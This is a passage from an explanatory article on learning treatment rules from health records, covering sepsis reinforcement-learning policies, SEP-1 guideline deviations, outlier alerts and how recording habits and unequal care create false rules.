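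A result like this is more believable than a new strategy for every patient, because the weights are less extreme and doctors can examine two disagreements in detail. An unrecorded reason for giving or withholding the drug could still account for the 1.6 points.

### How strong is the case for the AI Clinician?

Imperial College London's news article *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the AI Clinician's decision matched or was better than the doctors' 98% of the time. Treatment records can't show this directly, because each patient received only one treatment at each step and nobody knows what the alternative would have done. The investigators' registry entry states more modestly that the estimated value of the AI's strategy was, on average, reliably higher than that of clinicians. From this work, the investigators estimated a 10% relative reduction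 in deaths, or more than 1,000 lives saved a year in the UK.

That estimate rests on little data where the AI Clinician departs most from practice. In nearly a third of its states, at most 5% of patients had received the recommended action. If the policy always takes that action, one such step multiplies a matching patient's weight by at least 20, and two steps multiply it by at least 400. A few patients can then dominate the result. The concordance plot adds little evidence, because hidden differences in illness could also produce it.

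### What OVISS's numbers mean

The vasopressin study, OVISS, has more supporting evidence. Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated by weighted importance sampling that their model would earn 31 more reward points per patient than clinicians did (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The advantage appeared in all three external datasets. Among 628 held-out patients from the California hospitals where they trained the model, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129), so that result is compatible with substantial harm.

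The 31-point gain is hard to convert into a number of lives saved. Each death subtracted 20 points and about 41% of the external patients died, so removing the penalty for every death would add only about 8 points per patient. Most of the gain would have to come from hours survived and better measurements. Kalimouttou and colleagues also report a difference of 29 for the mortality part of the reward alone, but that figure seems to use a different scale.

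For their second result, they compared hours when clinicians' decisions agreed with the model to hours when they didn't, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in the hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such research, overstates this result by describing it as a projected reduction in mortality if the model had guided treatment, since clinicians' decisions can agree with the model without being guided by it.

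Kalimouttou and colleagues tested how easily confounding could explain the result. The E-value is the smallest association, expressed as a risk ratio, that a hidden factor would need to have with both agreement and death to explain the finding away. The standard formula is

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)].

When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here the risk ratio is √(1/0.81), or 1.11, which gives the reported E-value of 1.46. The same calculation for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1, 0.91, gives an E-value of about 1.27. A hidden factor that made agreement 27% more likely and death correspondingly less likely could therefore be enough to make the result statistically uncertain.

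One such factor could be how quickly doctors control the source of infection, for example by draining an abscess. The data did not include the source or when it was controlled, and a team that acts quickly on the infection might also start vasopressin early.

The researchers also tested for two effects that should not exist. Agreement with the model had no clear association with whether patients died in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour, and a rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began had no clear association with mortality. The first check is weak, because hidden severity would make death more likely without favoring odd hours. The association between agreement with the model and mortality weakened when the researchers gave later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.11.

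Some evidence supports OVISS. Simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, were associated with higher mortality than clinicians' decisions, so the analysis doesn't favor every fixed rule. But those rules mostly start the drug once patients are very ill, and imperfect adjustment for severity would make them look worse than they are. An earlier randomized trial of vasopressin also found a possible benefit in less severe shock, although the difference between its severity groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.10). OVISS makes early vasopressin a good candidate for a trial.

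### Whether a policy works in other hospitals

OVISS also shows why a policy's advice may look new when the policy is applied at different hospitals. Clinicians in the California hospitals started vasopressin at a typical norepinephrine dose of 0.14 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.60 in Pennsylvania. The model, trained on the California records, recommended starting at 0.20 in Pennsylvania. Its apparently original advice about timing may therefore partly reflect California practice. That practice would not explain why the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, since California clinicians gave it to only about 25%.

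The records differ too, because Pennsylvania's include care outside intensive care units, such as in the emergency department, while the Boston and 208-hospital datasets cover only intensive care. If a patient developed shock in an emergency department, the Pennsylvania data could show when it began, while the other two could show arrival in intensive care as the start. Time since shock began was among the four inputs that most influenced the model.

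A policy can also do worse for some patients even when its average result is favorable. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a program that finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. For 6,928 MIMIC patients, weighted importance sampling estimated the program's value at 2.97 points above the clinicians' (1.22 to 4.61).

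The advantage disappeared in complicated cases. The program's estimated value was 1.43 points below the clinicians' where the plausible treatments differed widely, and 2.98 points below where patients had abnormal results in at least five body systems. Neither shortfall was significant by itself, but in both groups the program did significantly worse relative to clinicians than it did in other patients. Severity alone doesn't seem to explain this, since the program kept most of its advantage among patients with high organ-failure scores. Clinicians probably rely most on unwritten rules in these complicated cases.

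### What doctors do with the advice

These estimates assume that doctors follow the policy exactly, but they can change or reject its advice. Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned 228 American critical care physicians to one of three kinds of advice from the same program. Each physician made decisions about four to six complicated cases based on real patients, including one case without advice. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand without seeing the program's output.

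| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice significantly changed how well physicians did. But those who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. When it was poor, they often chose a neighboring treatment, for instance by accepting the suggested fluid but changing the vasopressor. Some wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient.

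Advice on which options to avoid is the closest match to an inferred prohibition, and it discouraged good care the most. When this advice was poor, physicians chose a treatment on the list 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice, and some of the treatments they gave up were good.

The experiment measured agreement with experts, who may share the same unwritten rules, rather than survival. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* faced a similar difficulty when it tested doctors with safe and unsafe advice. Its researchers acknowledge that one could argue sepsis treatment has no ground truth. They designed the unsafe advice so that most clinicians would find it inappropriate, and an independent panel checked it. This design can show whether doctors catch advice their colleagues would reject, but not whether they would accept unfamiliar advice that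 is better than current practice.

In a smaller study, 24 intensive-care clinicians talked through four simulated cases while using a version of the AI Clinician. Most accepted parts of its advice and rejected others, according to HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU*. They worried that it had incomplete information about the patient, and incomplete information is also the main weakness of the estimates from records.

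### Studies at the bedside

The AI Clinician's developers planned two studies with current patients. The first, XP1, ran the system in "shadow mode," in which off-duty intensive-care doctors reviewed its recommendations and the doctors treating the patients did not see them. The registry entry lists a target of 15 patients and its status as "enrolling," and Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* gives a planned duration of about 19 months. The later entry for the second study describes XP1's testing in the past tense, but neither entry reports results.

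The second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units, with 64 participants, including doctors and patients. It would exclude patients whose doctors had already decided to limit treatment, which would remove one major source of confounding. The developers planned to finish in June 2023. In June 2026, a copy of the study's registry record still listed its status as "unknown" and its last update as February 2023.

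XP1 and XP2 could show whether the system works with live records and whether doctors find its advice acceptable, but they are far too small to detect an effect on deaths. If usual mortality is 30%, the claimed 10% relative reduction would lower it to 27%, and a trial would need about 3,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

XP2's developers describe it as preparation for a large randomized trial, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say that OVISS needs randomized trials before doctors use it at the bedside. Neither study randomly assigned patients to treatment under its policy. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, found that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

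Random assignment would solve the problem in the mottled-skin example even if nobody recorded which patients had mottled skin. About half the patients in each group would have it, survival would be close to 65% in both groups, and the apparent 15-point benefit would disappear.

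## What departures from written guidelines reveal

A guideline deviation is a recorded treatment decision that departs from a written recommendation applicable to that patient. Deviations are a useful place to look for unwritten rules because when many clinicians depart from the same recommendation for the same kind of patient, they may share a good reason that the guideline leaves out. The pattern may also result from a staff shortage, a mistaken belief or a habit of leaving things out of notes.

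### How a program detects a deviation

The first step is to turn the recommendation into criteria for which patients it covers and the action they should receive. Toussi and colleagues did this for the French diabetes guideline. They listed the six patient characteristics it used, worked out all 192 combinations, and merged them into 16 patient profiles. A program can then find the patients who fit each profile and compare the recommended action with the recorded one.

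For sepsis, American hospitals already do this under SEP-1, a set of early treatment steps that the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services uses to score them. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. A patient has severe sepsis once the record shows a suspected infection, at least two signs of inflammation and a failing organ, all within six hours. "Time zero" is when the last of these appears. Clinicians then have three hours to measure lactate, take blood cultures and give antibiotics. If the patient has low blood pressure or a lactate of at least 4 mmol/L, they must also give 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight. Some patients need further steps within six hours. A case fails if clinicians miss any required step.

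A small change in the definition of time zero can create a false deviation. Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure is 88 mmHg at 08:00, and a fever and fast heart rate follow at 08:30. The doctor first writes "possible pneumonia" at 10:30 and gives antibiotics at 12:00. Under SEP-1, time zero is 10:30, so the antibiotics are on time. *Impact of a Mental Health Diagnosis on Emergency Department Adherence* instead defined time zero as the earliest sign of organ dysfunction, which here is 08:00, so the same antibiotics are an hour late.

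Errors in eligibility can have a larger effect. Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care*, started with 400 emergency visits with a sepsis diagnosis and excluded 99 because the patient did not meet the criteria for severe sepsis or the sepsis began outside the emergency department. A program that relied on the diagnosis alone would have checked about a quarter of these visits against a rule that didn't apply. Doctors can also disagree about who is eligible. *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* found poor agreement among intensivists, even those confident in applying the definitions.

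Some recommendations also depend on a calculation. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung injury, doctors limit the tidal volume, which is the size of each breath from the ventilator. They set it per kilogram of predicted body weight, which for women is usually

45.5 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4).

A woman who is 165 cm tall has a predicted weight of 57 kg, so a breath of 400 mL is 7.0 mL/kg. If somebody mistypes her height as 155 cm, her predicted weight falls to 48 kg and the same breath becomes 8.4 mL/kg. Her record would then show a deviation from a limit of 8 mL/kg, even though her treatment was correct.

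### How often clinicians follow the recommendations

Rhee and colleagues reviewed 590 sepsis cases from four academic hospitals between 2019 and 2022 and found that 56.8% met SEP-1. They put national compliance at about 60% in 2023, while *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* gives a hospital average of about 49%. Bean (2026), in *25 hospitals with the highest SEP-1 scores*, lists hospitals that scored 95 or above in the year to June 2025.

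These scores make care look worse than completion rates for individual steps do. If clinicians complete each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, a patient who needs four steps has an 81% chance of passing, and one who needs seven has a 70% chance. Reviewers can also stop at the first failure, so they may undercount problems with later steps. In Rhee and colleagues' data, the most common reason for failure was too little fluid (31% of failed cases), followed by not repeating a high lactate (20%) and late antibiotics (16%).

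Measured adherence to tidal volume guidelines depends heavily on the limit used to define it. *Lung-protective ventilation strategy in acute respiratory distress syndrome*, a 2025 review, reports that clinicians followed the recommended 6 mL/kg in 20% to 39% of cases. *Recorded body height and sex differences in lung-protective ventilation* studied 798 patients at a German hospital from 2013 to 2023 and found adherence of 76.1% in men and 55.3% in women. The women's median volume was 7.6 mL/kg, yet more than half of them counted as adherent, so this study evidently used a looser limit.

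Once the researchers accounted for height and other characteristics, sex made almost no difference to tidal volume, so the gap between men and women probably doesn't reflect a rule about treating women differently. A likely explanation is that clinicians choose similar volumes for everyone and adjust them too little for short patients.

### Why clinicians depart from a guideline

The same deviation can have very different causes. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical patient who should have received 30 mL/kg of fluid but whose chart shows less.

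| Reason | What happened | What the deviation reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Justified exception | The patient's lungs were already filling with fluid | Possibly an unwritten rule |
| Patient refusal | The patient declined further treatment | This patient's wishes |
| Lack of resources | Nobody was free to place a working intravenous line | A problem with staffing or equipment |
| Disagreement with the evidence | The doctor thinks 30 mL/kg is too much for most patients | An opinion, which colleagues may share |
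| Oversight | A nurse was called away and forgot the second bag | A mistake |
| Missing documentation | An ambulance crew gave a liter that the chart omits | Nothing about treatment |

Clinicians interviewed for *A pilot qualitative study to explore stakeholder opinions regarding prescribing quality indicators* worried that outside assessors ignore side effects, contraindications and patients' refusals. One diabetes specialist complained that officials see an 80% score for prescribing metformin, a common diabetes drug, and expect 100%. *From exception to insight*, a study of appeals against hospital quality scores, reports that some patients also miss the recommended treatment because they arrive too late for it.

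Doctors can depart from the same recommendation for different reasons. The 2025 ventilation review attributes large tidal volumes partly to difficulty in calculating predicted body weight, which is a source of error. It also mentions doctors' reluctance to accept the higher carbon dioxide levels that small breaths cause, which is closer to disagreement with the evidence. In other cases, doctors judge that the standard volume is too small for a particular patient, and those decisions could reflect an unwritten rule.

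*Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* explains that the adherence rate also depends on how researchers count exceptions. Suppose seven of ten patients get a recommended drug, one doesn't because he is allergic to it, and two miss it for no good reason. Adherence is 70% if researchers count the allergic patient as a failure, 78% if they leave him out, and 80% if they credit the doctor for withholding the drug.

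### When better notes remove the deviation

A randomized trial by Boussina and colleagues shows how much documentation can matter. They assigned 66 emergency physicians at two San Diego hospitals to either rapid feedback on their SEP-1 cases or the usual process. A small language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, assessed from each patient's chart at discharge whether the care had met SEP-1. The model ran three times on each task, and the majority answer was used. Experienced reviewers then checked every eligible case and made the final decision.

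Physicians in the rapid-feedback group got an email about each case. If the case had failed, the email gave the reasons and explained how to improve the care or the documentation. The other physicians heard about a case only if it was among the 20 a month that the health system reported to the government, and they usually heard three to four months later.

The model agreed with the reviewers in 92% of cases, which is good enough to speed up a review but would leave about one case in 12 wrong without one. Compliance was 82.9% with rapid feedback and 70.1% without it. In the main analysis, the difference was 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). Most of it came from the fluid step:

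| | Usual process | Rapid feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the analysis of fluid volume | 57 | 73 |
| Received at least 30 mL/kg | 38 (67%) | 54 (74%) |
| Received less | 19 | 19 |
| Failed the fluid step | 16 | 3 |

SEP-1 allows less fluid if the physician documents a reason, such as heart failure, kidney failure or concern about fluid overload. Nineteen patients in each group received less than 30 mL/kg, but one group had 16 failures and the other had three. The difference in fluid volume could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.36). Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that the higher scores may reflect better documentation of exemptions rather than a change in treatment. A program that mined the original records for deviations might therefore have counted many justified decisions as failures. The trial found no significant difference in deaths, but it was too small to detect one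 reliably.

The groups were also uneven, with 180 patients in the rapid-feedback group and 121 in the other. A physician who rated the trial for McMaster University's KT+ service warned that doctors knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their selection of patients. Another questioned whether it was a cluster-randomized trial, meaning one that assigns groups of patients together. The trial did randomize physicians, each with their own patients, and the analysis allowed for this grouping.

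Boussina and colleagues attribute the imbalance to differences in shifts and to physicians who left. Their figures partly support this. Thirty physicians in the rapid-feedback group had eligible patients, compared with 23 in the usual-process group, and the average number of patients per physician was similar, at 6.0 and 5.3. But seven physicians in the usual-process group had no eligible patients, compared with two in the rapid-feedback group. Eligibility depends partly on whether a doctor writes down a suspected infection, so the emails could have changed which patients were eligible. The result is reasonable evidence that feedback improves scores, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

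### Were the deviations right?

Other doctors can review departures from guidelines to judge whether they were justified. Persell and colleagues arranged such reviews in 2010 for cases in which physicians had recorded a medical reason for not following a quality measure. The reviewers found the reasons appropriate 94% of the time, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* quotes the researchers' conclusion that peer review can also identify "myths and misconceptions." If several doctors shared a myth, it would look like an unwritten rule in the records.

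The 94% applies only to deviations with a recorded medical reason. A doctor who forgets a drug doesn't record a reason, so the figure for all deviations is probably lower. The researchers also cautioned that results could differ where money is at stake, as it now is for SEP-1, because an exemption can protect a hospital's income.

Overridden alerts are also evidence, since the doctor received the advice and rejected it. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. This could mean that the prescribers were careless or that most of the alerts were useless.

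Later research has therefore looked at whether overrides were appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of override rates, doctors' reasons for overriding, and whether the overrides were appropriate. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, assessed both the alert and the physician's response to it. Researchers need both judgments because, if 80 of 100 alerts are useless, a doctor who overrides all 100 without reading them is right 80% of the time but misses every useful warning.

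### Why patient outcomes can mislead

Patients may do better when doctors follow the guideline partly because those patients were less sick. In Rhee and colleagues' study, 11.9% of patients whose care met SEP-1 died in the hospital, compared with 16.1% of the others. Patients in the second group were more likely to have septic shock, which requires more steps and carries a higher risk of death.

Clinicians read the full charts to find other differences that ordinary databases miss. Patients whose care did not meet SEP-1 were more likely to be confused, to need an urgent procedure such as a breathing tube, and to have another acute illness. All of these can delay treatment and make death more likely, even if the delay itself does no harm. Rhee and colleagues then adjusted for these differences in stages. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of death when care met SEP-1.

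| Patient differences included | Odds ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 (0.37 to 0.98) |
| Age, other diseases and background | 0.71 (0.42 to 1.18) |
| Plus source of infection | 0.71 (0.43 to 1.20) |
| Plus severity of illness | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.49) |
| Plus details from the full charts | 1.08 (0.61 to 1.91) |

The apparent benefit disappeared, but the final range is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. Some of the added factors may also have resulted from slow treatment. For example, if late antibiotics led to a breathing tube, adjusting for the tube would hide part of the harm. Among patients with septic shock, the estimate barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.53, but the group was too small to support a firm conclusion.

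Other evidence also gives little support for using survival to decide which deviations were mistakes. *The effect of severe sepsis and septic shock management bundle (SEP-1) compliance* (Ford and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies published up to November 2024. It found no evidence that compliance reduced deaths, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths*.

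### Flagging treatment that is unusual for similar patients

A program can also compare a decision with usual practice instead of with a guideline. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) used this approach to find possible errors in the care of 4,486 heart surgery patients. They divided each patient's record at 8:00 every morning and built a separate model for each drug and laboratory test. They trained the models on patients treated from 2002 to 2004 and tested them on patients from the next two years.

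If x is the patient's recorded state and y is what the clinicians did, the anomaly score is

1 − P(y | x).

The program calculates this score for the state before the decision and again for the state a day later, then uses the lower of the two as the alert score. Suppose a patient with low potassium doesn't get a supplement. If the model estimates that 10% of similar patients would go without one, the first score is 0.90. If the estimate is 30% for the patient's state the next morning, the second score is 0.70, which becomes the alert score. An omission therefore gets a low score if it would be normal for the patient's state a day later.

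Fifteen physicians assessed 222 alerts, with three rating each one. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three agreed.

| Alert | Number | Useful | Would act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory test | 101 | 66% | 65% |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 66 | 49% | 46% |
| Missing drug | 55 | 40% | 33% |
| All | 222 | 55% | 51% |

Among the 99 alerts with scores of 0.8 or more, 66% were useful. This rate was higher partly because most of the strongest alerts concerned laboratory tests, but the rates also rose within each type of alert. The physicians reviewing the alerts often disagreed, and any two of them gave the same answer on usefulness for 59% to 80% of alerts, depending on the pair.

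One useful alert concerned a patient whose week-long order for thyroid hormone had run out during a longer stay. Two false alerts flagged justified exceptions as possible errors. One recommended the anticlotting drug heparin for a patient who was returning to surgery because of bleeding, which was recorded only in the progress notes, and the program did not use those. The other recommended stopping warfarin, also an anticlotting drug, because a blood test result was high, but the patient had a mechanical heart valve and needed a higher level than most people.

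The study had no comparison group of ordinary decisions. *Identifying Deviations from Usual Medical Care using a Statistical Approach* (Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study of drugs in the first day of intensive care, included one. Its models found 53 unusual omissions among 3,000 patients, after the researchers excluded cases where the patient had received an equivalent drug. Twenty-three physicians then rated 12 of these omissions and 12 other cases without knowing which were which. They tended to rate a missing drug as more appropriate when the model had given it a higher probability. The researchers estimated that clinicians would act on up to 38% of the models' alerts.

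Broader coverage produces many more alerts. *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, a later study by Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues from the same group, estimated 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day. In its evaluation, 52% of alerts were judged correct. A 20-bed unit would therefore get 11 to 19 alerts a day, about half of them wrong.

Outlier alerts, which flag decisions that are unusual for similar patients, can help sort deviations from guidelines. A decision that departs from both the guideline and usual practice is more likely to be an oversight or an exception for one patient. A decision that departs from the guideline but is normal for similar patients could reflect an unwritten rule or a mistake that the whole unit makes. The alerts would not flag this second kind of decision, and they might even flag the one doctor who followed the guideline.

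### Adding written rules to a learned policy

Researchers can also use a guideline to limit what a program learns from records. den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, translated ventilation guidelines into a list of permitted actions for each patient state. Their program uses Q-learning, but a filter removes any treatment the guideline forbids. The policy is

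π(s) = the action with the highest Q(s, a) among those permitted in state s.

They tested the filter both on a finished policy and during training. The timing matters because Q-learning values each treatment on the assumption that the best next one will follow. Suppose the best next treatment is worth 60 points but breaks the guideline, and the best permitted one is worth 40. Applying the filter only after training will overvalue today's treatment, because its value was calculated using the 60-point treatment that the filter then blocks.

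The guideline also describes patient conditions that doctors should aim for. When den Hengst and colleagues turned these into extra reward points, they found no benefit. In MIMIC data, both versions of the filter made the policy safer, with a limited loss of estimated reward. Safety was measured by how likely the policy was to choose an action that the guideline permits, so the filter improves the score by design. The evidence on survival is weaker. One method estimated that the policies would do better than clinicians, but the effective sample sizes were low, especially for policies that always choose a single action.

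This combines the two sources sensibly, because the guideline sets the limits and the records help choose among the remaining options. But a strict filter blocks justified exceptions. By Prescott's estimate, enforcing a conditional recommendation as an absolute limit could be wrong for about a third of patients. A wrong height in the chart would also become more serious, because the program would enforce the wrong tidal volume.

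### Less fluid for patients with heart failure

Suppose a patient with septic shock and chronic heart failure weighs 80 kg. SEP-1 calls for 30 mL/kg of fluid, or 2.4 liters, but the doctor gives 1 liter, checks the patient's breathing and starts norepinephrine. Of 200 similar patients at the same hospital, 120 received less than 30 mL/kg. A program could easily report a rule that clinicians restrict fluid in heart failure.

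A chart review might divide the 120 cases like this:

| Finding | Patients |
|---|---|
| Not eligible, or some fluid missing from the record | 20 |
| Patient declined treatment | 10 |
| Staff could not give the fluid in time | 10 |
| Doctor recorded concern about fluid overload | 50 |
| No reason found | 30 |

Only the 50 patients with a recorded concern directly support the rule. The hospital also needs to compare patients who have heart failure with those who don't. If 30% of patients without heart failure received less than 30 mL/kg, compared with 60% of those with it, the condition probably influences the decision. If 55% of patients without it did, most of the pattern reflects how the hospital treats everyone. This is a real possibility, since a third of the usual-process group in San Diego received less than 30 mL/kg.

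The documented exemption for heart failure in SEP-1 is already a written rule. The unwritten part would be how much fluid doctors give instead, when they stop, and how soon they turn to norepinephrine. Calling that an unwritten rule would be justified if:

- the charts confirm that the patients were eligible and that the fluid totals are complete
- most doctors do it, including those at other hospitals with different routines
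- notes from before the outcome was known give fluid overload as the reason
- patients with heart failure who are clearly dehydrated get more fluid
- doctors who give less fluid check the patient more often or start norepinephrine earlier.

The last two would be especially persuasive, because forgetting to give fluid or failing to record it wouldn't produce them. This evidence could show that doctors restrict fluid deliberately, to benefit the patient, but it would take a randomized trial to show that patients do better as a result.

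The notes also need careful reading, because hospitals teach doctors what to write. *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures* (Nassem, 2025) describes a community hospital that tried to raise its 57% compliance rate with a ready-made sepsis note and, later, a compulsory paper form. A standard phrase such as "fluid limited due to heart failure" may be there mainly to satisfy SEP-1, so a note that the patient's oxygen level fell after the first 500 mL is much better evidence of why the doctor stopped giving fluid.

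## When recording habits and hidden circumstances look like rules

Many entries in a health record, like the ready-made phrases in sepsis notes, reflect something besides the patient's condition, and some facts that determine treatment are never recorded. The table lists seven ways this can happen, each with a false rule that a program could infer.

| Source of the pattern | What happens | False rule |
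|---|---|---|
| Worried staff | Nurses request extra lactate tests when a patient looks worse | Frequent lactate tests harm patients |
| Default order sets | The admission form for shock includes a daily liver test unless the doctor unticks it | Patients on norepinephrine need daily liver tests |
| Billing codes | An insurer pays for a scan only with a certain diagnosis, so staff add that diagnosis whenever they order the scan | Patients with this diagnosis need the scan |
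| Copied notes | A doctor pastes "hold blood pressure tablets" into each day's note after the reason has passed | Withhold the tablets for a week after shock |
| Undocumented limits on care | A family declines further treatment, and a nurse lowers norepinephrine while lactate rises | Lower norepinephrine when lactate rises |
| Shortages | No dialysis nurse works at night | Dialysis should wait until morning |
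| Unequal treatment | Doctors give women less vasopressor than equally ill men | Women need lower doses |

More accurate documentation would help with the copied note and the billing code, which misstate the patient's care or condition, but not with the dialysis times. The hospital did start dialysis only in the daytime, so the recorded times are accurate, but the record omits the reason.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, cite research showing that financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. If many of the new patients had mild symptoms, depression treatment would appear to become gentler on average, even if doctors treated each kind of patient as before.

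### What a test order reveals before the result

Doctors usually order a test because something about the patient prompted it, so the order is informative even before the result is known. Agniel and colleagues measured this in the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they examined how well an order for it predicted whether a patient was alive three years later.

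For 233 of the tests (86%), simply having had the test was associated with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol measurements and other tests typical of routine checkups, they were more likely to survive.

The researchers then compared the predictive value of each test's result with that of its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the patient's previous test of the same kind. For 36 of the 210 tests they could compare, neither the result nor the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the other 174 (68%).

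White blood cell counts, which doctors use to look for infection among other things, show how large the effect can be:

| When the patient had the test | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | High | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous test | Low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous test | High | 95.3% |

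Patients with a normal result at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Whether the patient was in the hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the effect of the hour.

Each of these models used only one type of test, so timing may add less when a program also has blood pressure, diagnoses and dozens of other measurements. The hour of a test is probably also less informative in intensive care, where staff draw blood around the clock. The 68% figure is a share of laboratory tests, so it doesn't measure how many inferred treatment rules are artifacts.

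Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should not dismiss these effects as noise, because they can improve predictions. That is true, but a treatment agent could change the habits that make the timing informative. If an agent started ordering white cell counts at 4 am for everyone, a 4 am test would no longer indicate that someone was worried about the patient.

### How good care made asthma look protective

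In a classic example of a false rule, researchers in the mid-1990s trained several programs to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One program produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than others in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of these patients would die at home and 8% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die under their usual care. The records would contain the 8% and the 11% but not the 25%. A hospital that used a program trained on such records to decide whom to send home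 would start with the patients with asthma, even though they most need to stay in the hospital.

Doctors rightly treated pneumonia aggressively in anyone with asthma. Because this worked, a program using only data on deaths inferred nearly the opposite rule.

The project's most accurate programs were neural networks. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they could not tell what similar errors the networks contained.

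Caruana and colleagues later returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a model that people can inspect:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve showing how one characteristic raises or lowers the predicted risk, and a few more terms cover pairs of characteristics. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor could now see the curve and redraw it or set it to zero. Deleting asthma from the data before training would be less reliable, because a program could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing, which is also in the data.

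This repair depends on somebody recognizing that the curve is wrong, as any doctor would with asthma. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients get earlier or more aggressive care, and would edit the curves if further investigation confirmed it.

Whether the model needs repair also depends on its use. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unedited version a good model for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under usual care. A hospital deciding whether to withhold that care needs a different prediction.

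### When unequal care becomes a rule

If doctors treat two groups of equally ill patients differently, a program that imitates the doctors will learn the difference. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, propose using this to detect unequal care. They would train a program on the treatment of one group, such as men, and apply it to the records of another, such as women. The gap between the program's doses and the doses the women received would estimate how differently doctors would have treated those women if they had been men.

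Jeong and colleagues prepared records of 9,306 intensive-care patients from MIMIC and described a second set of 54,594 patients from a New England hospital network. Their imitation program predicted doctors' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor fairly well, scoring 0.83 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. They left a quantitative comparison between groups to future work, and their evidence of different care comes from plots of average treatment over time. In these plots, women tended to receive less vasopressor than men but similar fluid doses until late in treatment, and racial groups differed in both treatments.

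The women in these plots may have received less treatment because they were less ill or had different infections, so the plots don't show that doctors undertreated them. The full method would adjust for recorded differences between patients, but a gap could still come from something the record omits. The method also wouldn't show which group got the better treatment. If men received 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute and equally ill women received 0.15, the men's dose might have been too high.

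A treatment program could still turn such a gap into a rule that women need less vasopressor. Removing sex from the data would not reliably prevent this, because height and weight would still partly reveal a patient's sex. Pruning the decisions that depart from the consensus, as Bovenzi and colleagues did, could also give Black patients with low blood pressure less influence on the final reward, because their care departed further from the consensus.

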